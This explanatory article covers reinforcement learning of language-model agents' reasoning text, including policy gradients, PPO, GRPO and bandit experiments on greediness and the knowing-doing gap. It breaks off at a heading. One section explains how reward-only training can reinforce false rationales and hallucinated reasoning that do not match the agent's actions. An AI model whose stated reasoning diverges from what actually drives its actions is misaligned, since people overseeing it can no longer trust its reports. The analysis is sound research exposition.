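# Reinforcement learning on the reasoning text of language-model agents in multi-step tasks

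## Language-model agents and the text they write before acting

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in an environment, such as a game, a website or a set of phone apps. At each step, the model receives a text description of the situation and writes a reply. Ordinary software then extracts an action from the reply and carries it out. Many agents write a short passage of reasoning before naming the action. This passage is called the rationale or, often in papers, the "chain of thought". Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, can change how the model writes both the reasoning and the action.

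In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a prompt describing a room with five buttons, colored red, green, blue, yellow and orange. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which stays fixed for the whole game and is never shown to the model. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. After the rules, the prompt lists the results so far, such as 0.3 for green, 0.1 for blue and −0.5 for orange. The instructions call for brief thinking and then an answer in the form ACTION=X.

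Suppose the model replies that green is ahead, that a single press is weak evidence about a noisy button, and that blue came close enough to try again. It ends with ACTION=blue. This reply is made up, but the procedure is real. A small program searches the text for the last valid action, or picks a button at random if it finds none. Here it presses blue and gets back a number, say 0.6. The result adds a line to the log, and the model receives the longer prompt.

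Once the model has named a button, its rationale has no effect on the game. If the model had written unrelated text before ACTION=blue, the chances of a good payout would have been the same.

### The loop and the mathematics behind it

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

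One complete attempt at a task is a trajectory. Its probability is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Training can only change the $\pi_\theta$ factors. Everything else belongs to the environment.

The aim is a policy with a high expected return, where the return from step $t$ onward is

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

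The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 at 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). In a game of known length, such as the 50 presses, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the return from the start is then the total payout.

The rationale comes between the observation and the action. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the formal description has the model sample a reasoning text $y_t$ first and then sample the action with that text in view. Writing $c_t$ for everything in the prompt at step $t$, the probability of the reply is

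$$\pi_\theta(y_t,a_t\mid c_t)=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid c_t,y_t)$$

The same weights produce both factors, so an update aimed at the action can also change the reasoning, and the other way round.

The formula has the prompt $c_t$ where the textbook has the state $s_t$, because a text agent seldom sees the true state of its environment. In a simulated household, it does not know what is in a closed cupboard, and two kitchens can look identical while the missing pan is in a different place in each. This is called a partially observable process. Murphy explains that, in principle, the agent should keep a probability for every possible hidden state and update these by Bayes' rule, but the computation is intractable for most problems. Basing each choice on the history of observations and actions needs less computation. This suits language models well, since the history is text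 and fits in the prompt. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, to human working memory.

The button game is unusual because the room's state never changes. Pressing blue leaves all five buttons as they were. This kind of problem is called a "bandit", after the slot machine. The best next press still depends on the past, because the log is the player's only evidence about the buttons' averages.

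Designers also decide how much of the past to include in the context. Schmied and colleagues kept only the most recent steps, and their log contains actions and rewards but not the model's earlier rationales. A rationale in the button game can therefore influence only one press, and a plan made at step 3 has to be worked out again at step 4. Other agents keep their old reasoning in the context, so both good and mistaken plans remain available.

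### Asking for reasoning in the prompt

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that many later agents followed. It expanded the agent's set of actions to include any piece of language. Such an action, called a "thought", doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, where it can support later thoughts and actions. The model was Google's PaLM-540B, with its weights frozen. The prompt contained a few handwritten trajectories, including thoughts, as examples for the model to follow.

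They tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where a typical task is to find a sheet of paper and examine it under a desk lamp. Over 134 unseen games, the best of six prompts with thoughts reached 71% success. When the thoughts were removed from the same trajectories, the best prompt reached 45%. The choice of examples also mattered a good deal, since the six prompts with thoughts averaged only 57%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success was 40% with thoughts and 30% without.

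Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand. It found that neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the particular content of the thoughts explained the performance, and that changes as small as replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt it. Yao and colleagues did show that the model they tested performed better when the same examples included thoughts, but their comparison cannot show that the model acted well because of what the thoughts said, and the later result gives good reason to doubt that.

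Whatever the explanation, the model itself was the same after the experiment as before it.

### Three ways to change the agent

Suppose the button-pressing agent settles on green too early, and its designer wants it to give untested buttons a chance.

The designer can add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to press every button once before repeating any. This only requires someone who can word the instruction, and it takes effect at once. It is also the least durable change, because clearing the context removes the sentence along with the log.

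Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, which Schmied and colleagues generated with the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), a standard method for bandits. UCB first presses any untried buttons. It then scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks the more often that button has been pressed, and presses the button with the highest score. The researchers wrote out this arithmetic as a rationale. In one example, green has averaged 0.54 over four presses and scores 1.04, red has averaged 1.13 over three and scores 1.71, and the text ends with ACTION=red. They generated 32,000 such games, or 1.6 million steps, and trained the model to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The fine-tuned model's results were close to UCB's.

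Demonstrations can also teach a small model a skill that prompting fails to bring out. When Yao and colleagues prompted versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters to answer questions by looking things up in Wikipedia, combining thoughts and actions did worst of the four formats they tried. After fine-tuning on 3,000 trajectories with correct answers, generated by the same approach, it did best. Good demonstrations are easier to get for some tasks than others. Bandit problems have a near-ideal formula to copy, but shopping sites have none, and it is expensive to have people write out their reasoning for thousands of purchases. Training on demonstrations also teaches the model to match the expert's tokens without taking into account the reward its actions earn.

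Reinforcement learning requires a reward and an environment in which to try actions, but no example answers. The agent writes its own rationales as it plays. An update then makes replies more likely if better-than-expected rewards followed them, and less likely if worse ones did. In the button experiments, the model played 16 games at a time, drawn from a pool of 512, which gave 800 presses per batch, and training ran for 30,000 updates. The training signal consisted of the payouts, a 5-point penalty for any reply without a valid action, and a term that kept the model close to its starting point. Because the agent learns from its own attempts instead of examples, the method can reinforce only what the agent tries. If it never presses the yellow button, it never receives a payout that could reinforce pressing it.

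After the context is cleared, none of the three agents has any record that green gave a reward of 0.3. The prompted agent is the same as it was before the game. The other two keep their altered weights, but a fact about green would be useless there because the average rewards differ from game to game. Schmied and colleagues used a large pool of games so that the model would not memorise rewards, and they tested it on games outside the pool. The weights can usefully retain a way of choosing. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the expert's way, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever way earned reward during training, together with any writing habits that accompanied it.

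The methods combine easily. The agent that learned from payouts still had the full instructions in its prompt at every step.

### Many steps instead of one answer

Much of the work on reinforcement learning for reasoning text has dealt with problems that have a single checkable answer, especially in mathematics. The model writes out a solution, and a program checks the final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats this as a decision process in which each token is an action and the state is the problem plus the text so far. The transition rule is trivial because each action just adds its token to the state. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes ordinary reinforcement learning on language models as a "degenerate" decision process with a single step, in which the model receives one prompt, writes one reply and gets one reward.

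Outside the loop that generates text, an agent has a second loop in which it acts and the environment responds. Schmied and colleagues also used tic-tac-toe, and in their sample game the agent takes the top left corner and its opponent the top right. The agent then takes the centre and the opponent the bottom right, so the agent has to block the right-hand column. The agent's earlier moves helped create this problem, and a different opening would have led to different boards and therefore different prompts. A mathematics problem, by contrast, stays the same however badly the solution is going.

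In the log of that game, every move so far has a reward of 0. The final reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and that one number has to be used to judge every move and every sentence the agent wrote before moving. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which moves and sentences deserve credit or blame for the result. Long mathematical solutions pose this problem too, but only for the parts of a single text.

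Mistakes can also last longer. A model that makes an algebra mistake can correct it before giving an answer, but an agent that has bought the wrong nightstand may be unable to undo the purchase. Murphy notes that in the multi-step setting, the effects of an action are typically unknown and may be random, the reward may come late, and some actions are irreversible. Researchers can restart a mathematical solution from any point by feeding the partial text back to the model. They can't return a live website to an earlier state this way, which makes it hard to compare several continuations from the same situation. Where the context preserves the agent's own words, errors can also lead to more errors. Yao and colleagues describe a frequent failure in which the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop, though they suspected that their way of selecting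 tokens was partly to blame.

The button game is between the two settings. Each press brings an immediate reward and the buttons never change, but the presses determine what the log will contain. Trying yellow may bring a smaller reward now but lead to larger ones twenty presses later, if yellow turns out to be the best button. Training on even this small game takes a lot of compute, because the model must write a new rationale at every step. At 500 tokens a step, a game of 50 presses takes 25,000 tokens.

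### Earlier agents that learned actions alone

Early reinforcement learning of language-model agents trained them to choose actions without first writing a rationale. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, to move around a grid world described in text. The prompt held the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions. The model computed the probability of each of six commands, such as "turn left" or "pick up", and the program drew one from the resulting distribution, so the model wrote no text. In one experiment, the researchers added the commands "sleep", "do nothing" and "think", which they chose because they were useless.

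Success on a mixture of tasks reached 80% after 250,000 training steps. On the simplest task, walking to a named object, an agent trained on reward for 400,000 steps succeeded 82% of the time. With the same number of steps, an agent that imitated a flawless scripted expert succeeded 73% of the time, and one that imitated the reward-trained agent succeeded 69% of the time. The margins of error for the imitators were 7 or 8 points, so the ranking is suggestive at best, and it comes from one small environment. It also contrasts with the result from the button game, where imitating an expert worked very well.

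Training gave the agent a rather narrow skill. Its success fell by 87% when the researchers replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward".

With only six commands, the program could compute the probability of every possible choice. A rationale rules that out. The probability that the agent presses blue is now a sum over every text it might have written first:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid c)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid c)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid c,y)$$

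No computer can add up all those texts, so training has to rely on the few that the model actually writes.

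## How a reward changes the reasoning text

The policy gradient method estimates how the weights should change, using the replies the model wrote and the rewards that followed them.

Let $h_t$ be the history in the prompt at step $t$, $z_t$ the rationale and $a_t$ the action. As before, the probability of the whole reply is $\pi_\theta(z_t\mid h_t)\,\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,z_t)$.

The aim is to raise the expected return $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta J$, is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and calculus gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, so

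$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories, which a program can estimate by playing some games. The logarithm also turns the long product $p_\theta(\tau)$ into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the environment's responses do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out:

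$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid h_t)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,z_t)\big)\Big]$$

Moving the weights along $\nabla\log\pi$ of a text makes that text more likely. The reward $R(\tau)$ multiplies both the term for the rationale and the term for the action, so it trains both even though the environment responds only to the action.

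The rationale's term is a sum over tokens. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove that treating the whole reply as one action, or each token as an action, leads to the same objective. If pressing blue leads to a high reward, training therefore pushes up the probability of every word in "blue came close enough to try again". Most of the tokens affected in this way belong to rationales. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, counted tokens in the output of untrained Qwen2.5 models on two grid puzzles, Sudoku, and a shopping site, and found that reasoning made up between 85% and 97% of them. Their method gives those tokens less weight.

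### A worked example

Suppose that at some point in the button game the model always writes one of two rationales, E ("try something new") or G ("keep the best so far"). Exploring gives a reward of 1 and not exploring gives a reward of 0.5.

| Rationale | Probability | Chance of exploring afterwards | Expected payout | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.2 | 90% | 0.95 | +0.32 |
| G | 0.8 | 10% | 0.55 | −0.08 |

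The average reward is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.63. A rationale's advantage is its expected reward minus this average.

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for each logit is the option's probability times its advantage, which is 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 for E and 0.8 × (−0.08) = −0.064 for G. A step of size 5 adds 0.32 to E's logit and subtracts 0.32 from G's, which raises the probability of E from 0.2 to about 0.32. The advantage, the logit change and the new probability are all 0.32 by coincidence. The model now explores with probability 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.1, or about 0.36, up from 0.26. It explores more only because it writes E more often, since it still explores 90% of the time after E and 10% of the time after G.

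Training can also change what the model does after a given rationale. If the probabilities of rationales E and G stay at 20% and 80%, and a step of the same size is applied to the action logits instead, exploring becomes more likely after both rationales. After G, exploring earns a reward of 1 compared with an average of 0.55, so its probability rises from 10% to about 14%. After E, it rises from 90% to about 91%. The overall probability of exploring rises from 26% to 29%, or to 39% if the rationale probabilities are updated as well.

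For a single step with reward $r(a)$, the product rule separates the two effects:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_z\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(z\mid h)\,Q(h,z)+\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid h)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)\,r(a)$$

Here $Q(h,z)$ is the expected payout after rationale $z$. A real model uses the same weights for both parts, so they change together. Payouts improve both when the model writes E more often and when it explores more often after writing "keep the best so far". A reader can predict the model's actions from its rationales as accurately as before after the first change, but less accurately after the second.

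Real training uses the rewards of single replies, not the expected rewards in the table. In 8% of replies, the model writes G ("keep the best so far") but explores anyway. Such a reply earns a reward of 1, which is 0.37 above average, so the update makes G more likely. Far more often, the model writes G and doesn't explore. The reward is then 0.13 below average, and the update makes G less likely. Over all replies with G, the difference from the average reward is −0.08, as in the table, but it takes many samples to get close to that figure.

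### True and false rationales

These formulas have no term for whether the rationale is true. Suppose the model has never pressed yellow, and E is either the true rationale "yellow is untested, so try it" or the false one "yellow has given the highest reward so far". Both lead to yellow 90% of the time, so both have an advantage of +0.32.

Suppose the model starts out writing the true version with probability 0.05 and the false version with probability 0.15. The same step of size 5 raises these to about 0.07 and 0.23. The false version gains more because the gradient for each version is proportional to how often the model already writes it. The agent has become better at the game, but it also writes the false version more often.

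In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and a shopping site. They report that when the reward reflected only success at the task, the models wrote hallucinated reasoning that did not match the state of the environment. *C3* (2026) argues that most tokens with a positive advantage are consistent with succeeding at the task, but that training also reinforces a small subset of undesirable ones. It proposes a correction for this related problem.

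A false rationale often leads to bad actions. If "yellow has paid best so far" tended to come before poor presses, its average return would fall and training would discourage it. Training reinforces text that leads to good actions, so it favors true text only to the extent that truth helps the agent choose them.

Some methods directly reward a reasoning trace for making the correct answer more likely. In *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), the correct answer is known in advance. The model writes a trace, and the reward is calculated from the probabilities it then assigns to the tokens of the correct answer, for example by averaging them. Murphy similarly describes training a "thinking" model as maximizing the total probability of the answer over all possible thoughts, and notes that it can be hard to judge whether the thoughts themselves are correct. A trace with a faulty step can still score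 well if it makes the correct answer likely.

### Rewards-to-go, baselines and advantages

The formula above weights every reply by the return of the whole trajectory. For press 50, that return includes 49 earlier payouts that the press could not have affected. On average they contribute nothing to the gradient, but they add a lot of noise. Training therefore usually replaces $R(\tau)$ with the reward-to-go, the return $G_t$ from the current step onward.

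It also helps to subtract a baseline $b(h_t)$, an estimate of the return the agent would normally get from that point. Without one, every reply in the worked example has a positive payout, so every sampled reply gets a push upward. G would often gain simply because the model writes it four times as often as E. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the current reply leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all replies add up to 1:

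$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z,a\mid h)\big]=b(h)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{z,a}\pi_\theta(z,a\mid h)=b(h)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The usual baseline is the value $V(h)$, the expected return from history $h$. If $Q(h,z,a)$ is the expected return after a particular reply, the advantage is $A(h,z,a)=Q(h,z,a)-V(h)$. Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so many algorithms train a second predictor, called a critic, to estimate $V$.

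Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the critic's estimates with the rewards the agent actually received. It first computes how much better each step went than the critic expected, and then adds a discounted share of the later surprises:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

For example, an agent might win a game in three moves and receive a final reward of 1, with $\gamma=1$. If the critic's estimates before the moves are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the surprises are −0.1, +0.6 and +0.3. With $\lambda=0$ these are also the advantages, so training discourages the opening move even though the agent won. With $\lambda=1$ the advantages are the final reward minus each estimate, or +0.8, +0.9 and +0.3. With $\lambda=0.5$ they are about +0.28, +0.75 and +0.3. A low $\lambda$ gives less noisy advantages but depends on the critic being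 right.

Schmied and colleagues used rewards-to-go without training a critic for the button game, which has a fixed length. For tic-tac-toe, where the length varies, they attached a value predictor to the language model's last layer and used GAE.

Long rationales complicate this calculation because many programs run GAE token by token, applying $\lambda$ once per token. With $\lambda=0.95$, a surprise 200 tokens later is multiplied by about 0.00003. Ren and colleagues instead shrink the surprise once per step. In one run with a search agent, they found that a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's values within a trajectory lay between steps rather than within them. *ICPRL* (2026), a method for training agents on interactive control tasks, also discounts between steps but not between the tokens of one reply.

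### Limiting each update

A batch of games is expensive, so training usually makes several updates from it. After the first update, the weights are no longer the ones that wrote the replies. PPO allows for this with a ratio between the new and old probabilities:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(z,a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z,a\mid h)},\qquad L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big]$$

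The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the value in the button study, making a reply with a positive advantage more likely stops increasing the objective once the reply is 1.2 times as likely as before. For a negative advantage, the incentive to make the reply less likely ends when the ratio has fallen to 0.8. In the worked example, the probability of E rose from 0.2 to 0.32, a ratio of 1.6. If PPO applied its ratio to the choice of rationale, the incentive would end at 0.24. PPO only removes the incentive, so updates driven by other replies can still move the ratio past the limit.

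The RAGEN study and He and colleagues apply the ratio to each token separately, which limits changes to the full text less than it might seem. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every token is well within the limit, but the full text becomes about 7.3 times as likely. Ren and colleagues instead use the ratio for the whole reply. Murphy describes another algorithm, GSPO, which takes the geometric mean of the token ratios so that long texts don't reach the limit just because they are long.

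Clipping limits a single round of updates, but many small rounds can still take the model a long way. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this. It subtracts $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the objective, where

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z,a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,a\mid h)}\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Schmied and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and estimated the penalty from the sampled tokens because the full calculation was considerably slower, though it worked slightly better. At that setting the penalty is mild. In the worked example, the step from 0.2 to 0.32 has a KL divergence of about 0.041, so the penalty is 0.002, while the expected reward rises by 0.049.

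It might seem that the penalty would also keep the reasoning sensible. It keeps the reasoning similar to what the model wrote before, which is a different thing. Murphy gives the policy that would be best under a KL penalty. For a single step it is

$$\pi^*(z,a\mid h)=\frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,a\mid h)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential contains the action but not the rationale. Among replies that end in the same action, the mix of rationales is therefore exactly what it was before training. In the worked example, the original model wrote G before 31% of its explorations (0.08 out of 0.26). With $\beta=0.05$ the ideal policy explores almost every time, and it still writes "keep the best so far" first in 31% of those cases. Real training stops well short of this ideal, so the figure isn't a forecast. But the ideal policy has no reason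 to bring the words into line with the action.

### GRPO

A critic roughly doubles the time and memory that training needs, according to Murphy. GRPO avoids the need for one by starting several attempts from the same situation and comparing their returns:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

Suppose four attempts have returns of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Each advantage applies to every token in its trajectory. If an agent reasons soundly for nine steps and buys the wrong item at the tenth, the first nine steps also get −1. Only comparison with many other attempts can correct this, so some later methods compute advantages for single steps.

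If all four attempts have the same return, whether all succeeded or all failed, every advantage is zero and the task gives no training signal. Any other terms in the objective still change the weights. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. When returns barely differed, these two terms produced almost all of the weight change that looked useful, although they carry no information about the task.

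Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results a lot of weight. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, and each failure gets −0.26. Murphy notes that very easy and very hard tasks can make training unstable in this way. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which reduces the lone success's advantage to +0.94. The usual GRPO objective also averages over the tokens in each trajectory, so a failure of 2,000 tokens lowers each token's probability half as strongly as a failure of 1,000.

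Schmied and colleagues decided against GRPO because they thought comparing several replies at every step would multiply the computation needed to generate text and require an environment that can return to an earlier state. The RAGEN study only required restarting the whole task. Each batch had eight starting situations, with 16 attempts at each and at most five steps per attempt.

### Getting an action out of the text

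Training requires a rule for finding the action in the model's reply. RAGEN's format puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the action between another. The tags also mark where the reasoning ends, which is necessary for weighting reasoning and action tokens differently. The button game uses a looser rule that accepts ACTION=X anywhere in the reply. Schmied and colleagues found this rule more robust, especially early in training, when the model's output was sometimes malformed.

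When the program finds no valid action, it can end the trajectory, restart from the point of failure or substitute a random action. With a random substitute, the reply may get credit for a lucky action that it did not specify. A penalty for invalid replies counteracts this. In the button study, training was stable with penalties between 1 and 10 points but not with a penalty of 100. With the 5-point penalty, the models soon wrote only valid actions. RAGEN's penalty for a badly formatted reply was 0.1.

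The penalty can also affect the reasoning. The button agent had 256 tokens for each reply, and a rationale that used them all before naming a button would normally incur the penalty. The penalty therefore favors short rationales, regardless of how much thought the choice requires.

The program must also keep the environment's text out of the update. A trajectory alternates the model's replies with observations in one long sequence, and ordinary training code would treat all of it as the model's output. *ICPRL* uses a mask, a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for every reasoning or action token and 0 for every observation or prompt token. The mask follows from the derivation, where the environment's probabilities dropped out. Without it, a successful purchase would train the model to write the shop's confirmation page. The observations stay in the history, so the model can still read them when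 it chooses its next reply.

### Keeping earlier rationales

Schmied and colleagues left past reasoning out of the button agent's prompt. Length alone would be a reason to do so, because fifty rationales of up to 256 tokens could take up 12,800 tokens, and the prompt had room for 1,792. Murphy describes a similar compromise for longer tasks, in which the agent sees only a fixed window of recent states and actions and a critic estimates future reward.

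In the RAGEN-2 setup, the model sees all its earlier observations, actions and reasoning, which changes what it can learn from the reward. If the program discards the reasoning after each step, two replies that end in the same action have the same expected return regardless of their reasoning: $Q(h,z,a)=Q(h,a)$. This equality no longer holds when the reasoning stays in the history, because it can also affect later steps.

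Suppose the model writes at step 3 that yellow has given the highest rewards so far, which is false, and presses yellow. If that sentence is still in the prompt at step 10, it may lead the model to press yellow again when red would have been better. That mistake lowers the return, so the false sentence has a lower advantage than a true one that led to the same press at step 3. A useful plan can likewise get a higher advantage because of its effect several steps later. GRPO, however, lowers the advantage of every token in the trajectory equally, including those in accurate reasoning at steps 4 to 9. Training can single out the false sentence only by comparing many attempts, some with it and some without.

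## Bandit games: what prompted agents get wrong

The button game is a multi-armed bandit whose "arms" are the buttons. Because pressing a button never changes the game, a poor result comes from either bad luck or how the player gathers and uses evidence. Schmied and colleagues used bandit games to test Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters before any reinforcement learning. They found three faults, which they call greediness, frequency bias and the knowing-doing gap.

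### Regret and the UCB rule

Total payout is a poor way to compare players, because some games have better buttons than others. Researchers usually measure regret, the reward lost by not pressing the best button every time:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\big)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best button and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payout of the button pressed at step $t$. Because the formula uses averages, pressing a bad button counts as a loss even when it happens to pay well.

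Suppose one button pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, and both otherwise pay nothing. Each press of the worse button adds 0.1 to the regret. A greedy player tries each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, the better button pays 0 on its only trial and the worse one pays 1. The worse button's average then stays above 0, so the player never returns to the better one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a similar classic example and cites proofs that such failures remain fairly likely even when the greedy player starts with many presses of each button.

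UCB, the rule that supplied the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, avoids this trap through its bonus for rarely pressed buttons. Its formula is

$$\text{UCB}_t(a)=\bar r_t(a)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Here $\bar r_t(a)$ is the average payout of button $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The values below use $\alpha=\sqrt2$ and a log of 11 presses in one of Schmied and colleagues' prompts.

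| Button | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Any other | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

UCB would press one of the untested buttons. If blue and green were the only buttons, it would press green. If that press then gave a reward of 0, green's value would drop to 1.48, blue's would rise to 1.60, and UCB would go back to blue.

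### Greediness

Schmied and colleagues measured action coverage, the share of available buttons that the agent pressed at least once, averaged over 64 games of 50 presses each. With ten buttons and a written rationale before each press, the 2B model covered 40% of the buttons and the two larger models covered 65%. Without rationales, all three covered about 25%. With 20 buttons, the largest models covered only 45%.

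Coverage stopped rising after about ten presses, even in games of 100 presses, because the models had settled on the best button they had found. If the payouts had no effect on when the models stopped trying new buttons, 65% coverage would mean that they never pressed the best button in 35% of games. The true figure is probably lower, since a greedy player tends to stop exploring sooner after finding a good button.

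Low coverage is not always a mistake. With 20 buttons, UCB spends 20 of its 50 presses trying each one, and the 9B and 27B models finished with lower regret than UCB. The researchers attribute this to the short game. The ten-button result is better evidence of a fault, because UCB still has 40 presses to use what it learned from trying each button. When the researchers made the agent press every button once at the start, regret fell for all three model sizes. The models could choose reasonably once they had the evidence, but they didn't collect enough of it themselves.

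The wording of the game also affected coverage. When the game used numbered arms instead of colored buttons, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% with ten arms and to 60% with 20. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed the same early plateau as Gemma. With 20 buttons, the best coverage was 65% for the Llama models and 35% for the Qwen models.

### Frequency bias

A model may also repeat an action just because the log is full of it. In ordinary play this is hard to distinguish from greediness, since a greedy player fills the log with its favorite button. Schmied and colleagues therefore built the logs themselves, letting a random player make 2 to 10 presses and then repeating the last press up to 100 times. For each log, they computed the probability the model gave each of the ten buttons. Testing five target colors with five starting logs each took 25,000 runs of the model.

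A choice counted as "frequent" if it was the most common button in the log, and as "greedy" if it was the tested button with the best rewards. A button that was both counted as greedy, so every "frequent" choice passed over a button with better rewards in the log. The 2B model made the frequent choice 96% of the time and became more certain with more repetitions. The 27B model made it only 14% of the time and became less certain, but it often chose greedily instead.

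Few real games would produce a log with 100 presses of a bad button. The test also measures the probability of an action given the log alone, so it doesn't show whether writing a rationale would have helped. Still, it suggests that pressing a button early on can make a small model more likely to press it again, even when the reward is low.

### Measuring the knowing-doing gap

In the third test, the researchers prompted the 27B model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the value of every button and act on those values, with up to 2,048 tokens per reply. They left out the smaller models, which struggled with the calculation.

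A program extracted the values from the model's table and compared them with the true values. The table counted as correct if its highest value belonged to the right button, even if the numbers were wrong. An action was "optimal" if it had the highest true UCB value, and "greedy" if it had the highest value among only the buttons tried so far. The results below are shares of all steps.

| Model's UCB values | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action | Total |
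|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Schmied and colleagues give the share of correct rationales as 87% in their main text and 89% in an appendix, but their printed numbers add up to 90.3%. They also give two figures, 58% and 64%, for greedy actions after a correct rationale. The first is a share of all steps, and the second is a share of the steps with a correct rationale, since 58.1 / 90.3 is 64%.

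Under these definitions, a press can count as greedy only while some button is untested. Once the agent has tried every button, the best one it has tried is also the best overall, so pressing it counts as optimal. All of those greedy presses were therefore failures to try a new button, and this gap is largely the same fault as greediness, measured differently.

In most cases, "knowing" required little arithmetic. An untested button has an infinite value, so the model could get the right answer just by writing "infinite" next to it. At least 64% of the correct tables came from steps where this was possible.

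Other studies use different criteria for knowledge and get very different figures. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test with three arms and found that Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly at only 13.7% of steps, then chose the right arm at 41.6% of those. A model that small mostly lacks the knowledge to act on. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) studied cancer treatment decisions and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it. The gap was largest in the most cautious models, which sometimes listed the right treatment and then asked for more information. Mentioning an option is weaker evidence of knowledge than calculating that it is best, and asking for more information may be sensible.

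### Unused knowledge or a weak link

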